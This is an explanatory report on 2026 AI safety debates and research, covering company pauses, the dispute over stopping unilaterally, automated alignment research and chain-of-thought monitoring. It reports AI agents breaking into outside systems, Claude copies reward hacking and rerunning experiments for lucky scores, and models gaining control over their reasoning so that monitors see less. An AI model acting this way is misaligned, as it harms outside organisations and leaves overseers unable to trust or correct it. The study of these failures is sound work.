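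In March 2026 the campaign group StopTheRace.ai protested outside AI companies' offices, asking each to promise to stop AI research if every other AI company in the world agreed to do the same. Scott Alexander reported in *Open Thread 424* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had informally agreed to something like this in principle, and that Anthropic had expressed interest but made no explicit commitment in its new policy. Alexander considered the request reasonable but very unlikely to succeed. A company risks almost nothing by making a promise that takes effect only if every other company agrees, so Hassabis's agreement is weak evidence of what he would do under pressure.

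OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work later that year, after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after further incidents, OpenAI paused training of its latest models, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

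These pauses count against the most cynical view, that no company will ever stop while its rivals continue. But the companies gave up fairly little by pausing. OpenAI had a new flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market by 19 November, so the September pause probably delayed it by no more than a couple of months. A company whose agents are attacking outsiders also has ordinary commercial reasons to stop and fix the problem, since it could be sued and lose customers. Each company decided for itself what to pause and when to resume. Neither has yet had to stop for a danger it could only predict, or for long enough to let a competitor overtake it.

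### Whether to work inside the companies

In January 2025, Lintz advised researchers to consider jobs at the leading companies because the strongest models were there. That reason has become more persuasive since, because Anthropic's staff use new models before the public does, and the company kept much of the evidence about its research speed out of METR's published assessment. Someone who wants to know how far AI has automated AI research will learn more by working at Anthropic than by reading any public report.

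Employees also have influence that outsiders lack. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies fear their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need. He wants employees to object loudly, and sometimes to quit and speak publicly, while journalists and outside experts add to the pressure. He thinks this pressure has achieved a lot for the modest effort put into it and can work faster than legislation.

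A commenter on Lintz's post later judged that researchers outside the companies had often been better placed. One likely reason is that outsiders could study open models only a few months behind the best, so access to a private model was less valuable than Lintz expected. Outsiders can also compare several companies and publish unwelcome results. Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* describes interviews about extinction risk held by the research group Palisade. Most people who agree to such interviews have already left their companies. Current employees, especially at Anthropic, face cultural pressure to stay quiet and sometimes lack permission to speak. People who join a company to learn from the inside may therefore be unable to share what they learn.

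Some insiders decided they could do more good by leaving. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, researching pretraining, the stage at which a model gains much of its capability by learning from huge amounts of text. Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing ploy. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #195*, he later pledged to donate his equity. Robert O'Callahan then left Google, where his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought AI was already progressing too fast.

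Coxon's letter reached far more people than most technical papers do. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, a long attack on the community that Coxon's worries came from, Duncan (2026) says that readers who have only recently heard of those worries probably did so because of the letter. The pollster David Shor found that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week around the time of the letter as in the previous year. The Hugging Face attack was also still in the news, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to Coxon.

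Coxon and O'Callahan both worked on making AI more capable. By leaving, they stopped contributing to what they feared, even if their employers soon replaced them. It is much less clear that a safety researcher who leaves stops contributing to the danger, and the remaining team may be worse at noticing it. Their example is therefore better guidance for people in capability jobs than for those in safety jobs. Timing also matters because an employee can resign only once. Someone whose objections still change decisions has more to lose by leaving than someone whose managers have stopped listening.

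### The turn towards pacing

Other employees stayed and asked for a way to slow every company at once, which people in the field now call pacing. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated research could make AI too capable for anyone to understand or control, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

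The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and several of Anthropic's founders. They asked for the ability to slow down but did not call for a slowdown, which probably helps explain why so many senior people could agree. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

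Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in the companies, coordination among the companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman pledged to match that commitment and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

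Altman and Amodei thus agreed most firmly on evaluators, the least demanding step, since evaluators don't slow a company down by themselves. Coordinating the pace would mean giving up progress, and competitors who agree to limit development may also break antitrust law unless a government permits it. Anthropic also sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November, so it now has many more investors who would lose money if it stopped.

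The companies would also have to agree on what to measure. OpenAI has proposed perplexity and published figures for its own base models over time, according to Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Measuring perplexity takes little compute, and a company would find it harder to manipulate than a benchmark score if an outsider chose the text and kept it secret. But perplexity applies to the base model, before any reasoning training. A limit on it would have missed all of DeepSeek R1-Zero's gain in mathematics, which came from reinforcement learning on an existing base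 model. Such a limit could help to pace pretraining, but the companies would need another measure for everything they do afterwards.

### Whether the evaluators have started

OpenAI had announced by late November that it would allow some form of embedded evaluators, whom Mowshowitz called "somewhat embedded". His account doesn't show that any of them had begun work there by the start of December.

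METR's October assessment at Anthropic came close to what Amodei described. METR had access to internal data, so it could judge the pace of research in a way that outsiders could not from released models. But Anthropic decided how much of the supporting evidence the public could see.

An embedded evaluator would be most useful with permanent access, a right to publish conclusions without the company's approval, and someone to alert who has the power to act. A company that invites evaluators in can grant the access and the right to publish, but someone with the power to act has to come from a government, or at least a board willing to overrule the chief executive.

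### Whether a slowdown would serve the companies ahead

Companies that lead today could benefit from an agreed slowdown. They would keep their customers, spend less on the next model and have less to fear from newcomers. Critics therefore suspect that the companies' warnings of danger are marketing, or an attempt at regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules in its own favor.

Mowshowitz replies that companies trying to spread such a story would not discourage their own employees from telling it, and that the most worried employees would not keep resigning to speak out. This is good evidence that the employees are sincere, but weaker evidence about executives, who can believe in the danger and still prefer rules that favour their company.

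A leaked draft of a federal bill, which Anthropic had been circulating privately, further supports the suspicion. As Wiblin describes it, only the Commerce Secretary could ask for a halt to training, and only from a single federal court in Washington. The government would have to prove that there was an imminent risk and that nothing less restrictive would work. Each order would expire after 45 days, so a one-year halt would take nine orders, and the government would have to prove its whole case each time. The draft would also have stopped states from requiring published safety plans or independent evaluations.

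These provisions would protect a frontier company from the government. They would not shut out small competitors, which is the advantage critics usually allege. They also fit badly with Amodei's public calls for restraint, since a company that wants everyone to slow down should want rules that can slow it down too. Mowshowitz mentions steps Anthropic has taken on its own and a second, later essay in which Amodei lays out five elements he thinks AI legislation needs. The best test of any such proposal is whether officials could use it to stop Anthropic over a serious risk that they could not yet prove was imminent.

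### The dispute over stopping alone

All the pacing proposals leave open what a careful company should do if nobody else agrees to slow down. Scott Alexander addressed this question in *Against SURA* in autumn 2026, and the replies continued into December. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". By his definition, which Mowshowitz quotes, SURA means that companies that take alignment seriously must stop even if they expect the race to go on without them. It also means that employees who take alignment seriously should quit, whether they work on safety or capabilities, and that countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if they expect others, such as China, to continue.

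Alexander compares SURA with two broad plans. Plan A is to work for a global pause, which he supports. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, he defends rules that would make such a pause verifiable. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and the chips would eventually carry software that lets either the US or China halt them.

Plan C applies if no global pause happens. Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes the plan in *Contra Scott on SURA* and strongly opposes it. Under the plan, the careful companies race to widen their lead over the careless ones. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before the careless companies catch up.

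Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so many of the futures in which humanity survives depend on Plan C. SURA might make a global pause a little more likely, but it would take careful people and companies out of the race, and Plan C depends on winning that race. Mowshowitz accepts that Plan A may fail and calls this Alexander's strongest point.

The trade-off can be written down. Let a be the chance of a global pause, G the chance that AI goes well with one, and C the chance that it goes well without one. If SURA raises a by x and lowers C by y, it improves the overall odds when:

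x(G − C) > (1 − a − x)y

Suppose a is 10 percent, G is 90 percent and SURA adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a pause. Someone who puts C at 75 percent should support SURA only if it lowers C by less than 0.9 points. Someone who puts C at 10 percent could accept a drop of up to 4.7 points. So two people who agree completely about politics can disagree about SURA because one is more afraid of Plan C.

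Alexander is fairly hopeful about Plan C. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Alexander puts the overall chance of doom at 25 percent and estimates that a really good version of Plan C would work at least 90 percent of the time. Oliver Habryka replied that he found it extremely wild to expect one side with a lead of 6 to 12 months to solve alignment alone. Mowshowitz is very unsure, though he agrees that a series of imperfect fixes might hold long enough for AI systems to take over alignment research. He rejects Alexander's view that models inherit virtue by learning to imitate people, and he doubts that the companies would carry out even a good plan well. He also says that nobody has a convincing plan for what to do with an obedient superintelligence.

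The lead that Plan C requires may not exist either. If the careful companies are OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the careless ones are the makers of the best open models, the lead is about four to seven months, and a final pause could gain no more time than that. If Anthropic is the only careful company, it has almost no lead. In November GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's newest model on the Epoch Capabilities Index and was three points behind it on another index. In that case Plan C works only if OpenAI joins the final pause, and OpenAI would face the same incentives shown in the table of payoffs, with far more at stake.

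Mowshowitz also questions whether SURA would harm Plan C. He thinks it would if every careful person left, but that a few more resignations could either help or harm the plan. He expects moderate versions of SURA to help both plans, because public alarm also puts pressure on the companies that keep racing. So far, Coxon's resignation fits Mowshowitz's view better than Alexander's, because companies competing for staff have reason to respond to it and one researcher's departure hardly changes which company leads.

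The moral disagreement is harder to quantify. Mowshowitz thinks building something that might kill everyone is wrong in itself, though he allows that extreme circumstances might justify it. Alexander had compared building such a system to using frontier models, which also supports the companies. Mowshowitz rejects the comparison because a customer contributes far less to the danger than someone who builds the system.

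Buterin objects that anyone who feels sure of being in the right could use the argument for Plan C. An American nationalist or a Chinese company, for example, could use it to justify speeding up. Buterin supports this objection with one of Alexander's own older essays, which urged people to prefer methods that favour whoever is right, such as honest debate, over methods that serve both sides equally well, such as violence. By Buterin's reasoning, racing, like violence, serves both sides equally well.

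Alexander answered that his first choice is still a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He objects only to surrendering after both have failed. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's comparisons to people who hate war but don't ask Ukraine to surrender, and people who want a world without nuclear weapons but don't ask one country to give them up while its enemies keep theirs. Pace offers other comparisons, including a citizens' militia that plans to overthrow the Mexican government before the drug cartels can, and then restore democracy. He asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the militia or arrest it too.

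Alexander's comparisons work only if the careful side's own efforts don't threaten everyone. A stronger Ukrainian army doesn't endanger humanity, but a company that builds superintelligence might, whatever its intentions, if it can't control the result. Which analogies people find convincing will therefore depend on how likely they think Plan C is to produce a safe system.

In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace considers the opposite error, in which the world stops too much. She thinks too little regulation would do vastly more harm than too much. She also thinks a society that stopped AI would be unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting it, because people would remember how useful it could be. If she is right, fear of a permanent halt is a poor reason to oppose stopping. Her argument does less to answer Alexander's worry that a careful company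 would stop while a careless one continued.

Much of the argument is about a version of stopping that few people defend. Alexander described SURA as close to a consensus among the communities most worried about AI, but Mowshowitz says even a weak form is a minority view. In the spring, Alexander had complained in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427* that debates about pausing kept getting stuck on the false claim that a pause has to be unilateral. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* divides the options more usefully into seeking an international stop and trying to make the transition go well even during a race. Someone can do the second kind of work at a university or a testing institute without helping any company race.

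In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a limited pause. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic would announce that it had stopped frontier training, using its own definition of a pause. It would move staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and would resume training if nobody followed. Alexander would prefer a promise to pause if others do. Irving argues that such a promise is no easier to get, because a company would first have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals really meant to comply, whereas it could start its own pause without making that judgment.

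The earlier payoffs show why this might be worth trying. Suppose both companies count a catastrophe as a loss of 10, and one pauses for the first tenth of the period to see whether the other follows. The company ends up at 2.05 if its rival follows. Otherwise it resumes and ends up at −1.55, compared with −1.5 if it had never paused. The trial is worthwhile if the rival has more than about a 1.4 percent chance of following, or about 4 percent if the trial takes a quarter of the period. This assumes that the company can make up lost ground, and that its rival also fears a catastrophe enough to prefer a joint pause. A rival that cares only about commercial payoffs would never follow. OpenAI and Anthropic have each survived a pause of several weeks, so they could withstand a trial of that length. The result would be some of the first direct evidence on whether a competitor will stop voluntarily.

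## Technical safety research with less time

A company that pauses for a few weeks can improve its monitoring or fix a security flaw, but it can't finish research that needs a decade. Many researchers who expect AGI soon therefore want the field to focus more on methods that already work on today's models, such as tests for deception, and less on work that may take decades, such as agent foundations. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason and make decisions.

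### What a short-timeline plan contains

Marius Hobbhahn (2025), in *What’s the short timeline plan?*, imagined an AI company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and will follow any safety plan that delays it by no more than three months. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. He assumed that researchers would have better versions of their existing tools, but no scientific breakthroughs and no major new laws or treaties.

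His plan has two minimum goals. The company must protect its model weights to at least the second-highest of RAND's five security levels by the time AI can replace a top researcher. And the first AI that greatly speeds up research, perhaps tenfold, must not be successfully scheming (secretly working against its developers while appearing to cooperate). The company would then use this AI to do a century's worth of safety research in under a year, before building anything stronger.

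The main safeguard is the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Hobbhahn wanted companies to keep this reasoning readable and accurate even if that made ordinary use twice as expensive and high-stakes use five times as expensive. Automated monitors would check both the reasoning and the model's actions. A second set of precautions would have to work even if nobody could read the reasoning. He also wanted researchers to learn how scheming develops, for example by searching 100 million real responses for signs of it.

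He gave lower priority to basic research on interpretability and on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily judge. He wanted this work to continue, but thought it too risky to rely on solving the fundamentals first.

Hobbhahn acknowledged that he hadn't said how much risk would be acceptable or how much each measure would remove, and that he didn't know whether the safeguards would fail in the same situations. Two monitors that each miss 10 percent of bad behaviour will together miss 1 percent if their failures are independent, but 10 percent if they miss the same cases. He also noted that a company unwilling to wait more than three months might not make sacrifices to keep its models' reasoning readable. The plan leaves the first automated researchers largely responsible for aligning the systems that come after them.

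One commenter pointed out that the plan assumes governments won't act in time, so it leaves out work that would make them more likely to act well. Another commenter, on the Alignment Forum copy of *What’s the short timeline plan?*, thought Hobbhahn had exaggerated how much was strictly necessary. They thought readable reasoning and good monitoring would very likely be enough to keep the first such AI from scheming successfully.

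### Whether unfinished theory is still useful

If AI does most of the research later, people may not need to finish long projects themselves. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, the forum writer Vladimir_Nesov (2025) argued that even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda could guide the work of future AIs. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AIs' judgment about which directions are promising. He thought this argument applied especially to agent foundations and decision theory, and that it held even for someone sure that AGI would come soon.

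Charbel-Raphaël replied that short timelines probably make such research about ten times less useful. Theory also takes time away from monitoring, testing and policy. If the theory is wrong, which it could be, it might lead AI researchers in a bad direction. Theorists also have an obvious motive to believe an argument that lets them continue their work unchanged.

His factor of ten is a guess, but moderately pessimistic assumptions lead to it. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that someone gives the agenda to AI systems with enough compute to pursue it, and a 50 percent chance that those systems do honest and competent research on it. If the human head start accounts for 40 percent of what they achieve, the agenda has a tenth of the value it would have had if people had time to finish it (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1). That may still be enough to justify the work for a gifted theorist who would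 be mediocre at building monitors, but someone who could do either well would do better to build monitors.

Much of the discussion of *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* was about the first of these probabilities. One commenter expected AI companies to assign automated researchers only to projects that company leaders respected, so theorists would need to make their work credible to them. Another replied that outsiders could use publicly available models instead. But if companies kept most of their compute for their own research, or stopped releasing their best models, outsiders could do much less.

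Researchers could test Nesov's claim by giving some AI teams an unfinished agenda and others only a general goal, then asking experts to judge the results without knowing which team produced them. Nesov's case would be stronger if the agenda made a large difference and AI companies were setting aside compute for such work. Charbel-Raphaël's would be stronger if AI teams chose equally good directions on their own, or if experts couldn't tell good theoretical work from bad.

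### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In an earlier study, Anthropic tested part of this idea on more practical problems. It gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a shared forum and asked them to find better ways for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026) reports that the copies recovered 97 percent of the performance gap, far more than human researchers did. The copies also found ways to raise their scores by reward hacking, or exploiting the measure of success instead of doing what it was meant to measure.

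In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a broader study that used Claude Opus 4.8. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks can measure.

| Failure | Behaviour that the tests penalise |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in documents or tool results |
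| Power seeking | Acting secretly or harmfully to gain a needless advantage |
| Deception | Stating something the model knows is false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the supplied source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Pursuing a stand-in for the goal instead of what the user wants |
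| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing |

For each failure, four AI agents first surveyed the published research. Five copies of Claude then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing ways to train a small open model and sharing their results. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The rules barred them from simply copying a stronger model's answers. Chen and colleagues scored each attempt on three to five benchmarks by how much of the distance to a perfect score it covered:

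safety gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75 percent of the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of the benchmark results, and this favours methods that help on all of them. A method that closes 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks but 10 percent on a third scores 43 percent, compared with 63 percent under an ordinary average.

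Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap. For all ten failures, they also improved results on a benchmark Claude had never seen, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

After the fixes, the models became worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, and in five of them their scores fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Anthropic's summary is therefore too generous in saying that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities. No single drop was statistically clear, but the check could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points, and a decline in all ten cases is hard to attribute to chance.

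### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Running one automated researcher cost about $4 an hour, while the participants earned $150.

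The paper doesn't present this as a direct contest, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero. A researcher who had seen that result might have fixed the problem in an afternoon.

Claude's result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and picking the top score favours lucky attempts. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error of about three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. For deception, the size of Claude's advantage depends heavily on which figures are compared. Claude closed 85 percent of the gap on average across several runs, while the average human proposal closed 20 percent. But Claude's best method did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

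The study also offers some evidence on Nesov's argument. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let Claude choose its own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, but every run had access to published research. When the team removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be chance.

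If this pattern is real, AIs doing research benefit from a field's published work but gain little from one more suggestion. Sycophancy research has many published methods, and 98 percent of Claude's proposals on the topic used the same known technique. Agent foundations has far less published work for an AI to build on and no comparable benchmarks, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether Claude could advance that field.

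### How much research people can hand over

The results are good evidence for letting AI search for fixes to failures that people have already defined and can measure. They are much weaker evidence for letting AI decide what to measure, which models did badly in METR's tests.

New failures also keep appearing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with a long-running model that the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI found them during limited internal use, paused access and built new tests. Chen and colleagues expect such failures to slow automated research, because an experiment that needs days of AI work allows far fewer attempts than one that takes 30 minutes.

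The work that remains for people limits how much faster the whole field can go. If AI does a share f of safety research k times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If AI does half the work ten times as fast, the whole job gets done only about 1.8 times as fast. Hobbhahn's tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over at least 90 percent of the work, even if it finished its share instantly. If METR is right about how much Anthropic's model development has sped up, automating half of safety research might not be enough to keep up with it.

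When Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8, it came closer to the task Hobbhahn had in mind. In about 60 hours it found a method that closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. But Sonnet 5 had optimised for the same kind of automated audit that produced these scores, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training. Sonnet 5 was only two points behind Opus 4.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the result doesn't show that a model could safely train a much stronger successor.

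### Can written reasoning still serve as evidence?

Anyone who hands research to AI needs to know whether the AI is doing the work honestly. Anthropic's monitor found attempted cheating in 39 of about 1,600 research transcripts, mostly Claude rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal misbehaviour in its written reasoning. Anthropic warned that future models might not.

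In July 2025, researchers from several AI companies called a model's chain of thought a promising but fragile source of evidence, and urged developers to consider how their design choices might affect it (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2025). That December, OpenAI tested chain-of-thought monitoring in 24 environments (*Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, 2025). OpenAI found that reading a model's reasoning worked much better than looking only at its actions and answers, and that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did little harm to monitorability.

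The evidence was still encouraging in March 2026. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes tests in which models had to change how they wrote their reasoning, for instance by avoiding a certain word. A model that can't do this will probably struggle to hide its thinking. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3 percent of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*.

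Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that six months later, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 60.9 percent of the time on tests of this kind, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. The rise across the three models is very large, but the figures aren't comparable with the 0.3 percent from March because these tests used shorter reasoning, which is easier to control.

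OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to write down incriminating information. Astra still did better on alignment tests, with about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Part of that improvement could be because Astra's reasoning gives monitors less to flag, though many kinds of misbehaviour are visible in a model's actions.

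Astra's design worried outside experts too. It uses looped transformers, which run text through the same layers of a network several times, so a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it out as text. Experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less concerned about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning.

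By November, OpenAI expected the problem to get worse. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that base models with lower perplexity, which are better at predicting text, can solve more tasks without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can also give a model more control over what it writes. The March study found that one form of reinforcement learning greatly reduced that control, so researchers don't yet understand the effect well. Control over written reasoning doesn't prove an intention to deceive. Inc. Russia notes that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control were no better at avoiding detection.

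Incriminating reasoning is still good evidence that something is wrong, but clean reasoning has become less reassuring. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of misbehaving on a project, and its monitor never raises a false alarm. If the monitor catches 90 percent of misbehaviour, a clean report lowers the chance to 1.1 percent. If it catches only half, the chance after a clean report is still 5.3 percent.

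Training might reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for writing reasoning that was informative about their final output. This made three test models easier to monitor after earlier training had made them harder to monitor. The reward doesn't come from a monitor, so it doesn't directly teach a model to satisfy one. A frontier model may be harder to repair than a test model in which researchers created the problem themselves.

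Companies could also accept a higher cost, as Hobbhahn suggested. OpenAI's December study found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can sometimes match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but it uses more compute. A company that serves millions of customers has a strong incentive to choose the larger model because it is cheaper to run.

The decline has weakened the commenter's view that readable reasoning and monitoring would very likely be enough for the first automated researchers. Hobbhahn had allowed for this by including precautions that don't depend on readable reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) similarly combines monitoring with isolated training environments and other protections.

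It also strengthens the case for some of the basic research that Hobbhahn ranked lower. If models write down less of their thinking, researchers will need other ways to find out what the models are doing, including interpretability. OpenAI called for auditing methods beyond written reasoning only twenty months after Hobbhahn published his plan. A field that had abandoned interpretability to save time would have had less to offer by then.

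## Persuading the US government

A company in a close race has little reason to pay for safety methods that its rivals skip, unless a government requires all of them to use those methods. Lintz thought advocates had designed their policies for a Democratic government, and that small adjustments would not make those policies work under Trump.

### How advocates changed their approach

In *The Game Board has been Flipped*, Lintz wrote that Fox News was "the new New York Times" for people trying to influence policy. He suggested courting people such as the podcaster Joe Rogan, and thought that closer ties with the AI ethics community would probably backfire for the time being. He also argued for giving up on European rules as a model, partly because the EU and the UK were already scaling back their plans for fear that Trump would retaliate against limits on American companies.

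Advocates found Republican allies, though more in Congress than in the White House. In September 2025, Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to make federal reviews of advanced AI mandatory. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, co-sponsored it, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Under the bill, the Energy Department, which also maintains the country's nuclear weapons, would conduct the reviews.

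Safety groups also learned to argue in terms of national security. When Trump set up voluntary reviews of models' hacking abilities in June 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI both asked Congress to make such reviews mandatory. Amodei and others cited competition with China to defend chip controls.

### From repeal to voluntary reviews

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he issued a second order, which the legal website Counsel Stack reproduces in part, requiring officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. In February Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In June the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI continued to test models, so the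 government kept some of the expertise that advocates had wanted it to build.

The administration then turned to state AI laws. The Senate had voted almost unanimously in July 2025 against a ten-year ban on such laws, but Republicans were trying again by November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. On 11 December Trump acted without Congress, issuing an order that created a Justice Department task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

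A president can sue a state or withhold some grants, but he can't cancel its laws. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has raised this objection at every step. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict, and EPIC replied that the agency had no such power.

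Lawsuits can influence legislation even without a ruling. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged Colorado's law in court, and in May the state replaced it before any judge had decided. EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not be the only reason for the change, because Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it.

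The White House first moved towards oversight in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic showed what Claude Mythos Preview could do. The Week's *AI* quotes a journalist at The Verge who wrote that the administration had "pulled a 180". Its next steps were more hesitant. CAISI announced new agreements to test companies' models, but was soon told to take the announcement down while the White House worked on an executive order, a person familiar with the matter told Axios for *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*. Officials reportedly considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea. Trump postponed signing the order on 21 May because he disliked parts of it, then signed it on 2 June.

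The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* has the director of the National Security Agency decide, based on a classified test, which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model. The developer and the government can also choose the early partners together. This resembles Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview, with federal agencies getting access first. Developers can decline to take part, and the order rules out using these provisions to create mandatory licensing.

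The order gave CAISI no role. It relied mainly on agencies that handle intelligence, finance and cybersecurity, and its tests cover cyber capabilities, not biological weapons or loss of control. Advocates had presented AI as a security problem, but the security policy they got was narrow. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that the administration's policy was hard to predict because it could change quickly with the president's views.

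### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on AI safety on 29 September. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, but it is voluntary (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

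Five days later Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Force would consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies. At its first meeting, the Force commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and model control. It also asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up ways to report incidents, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

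Members of the Force met the companies on 3 December and agreed on dates. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including checks that models don't access systems "in unexpected ways" |
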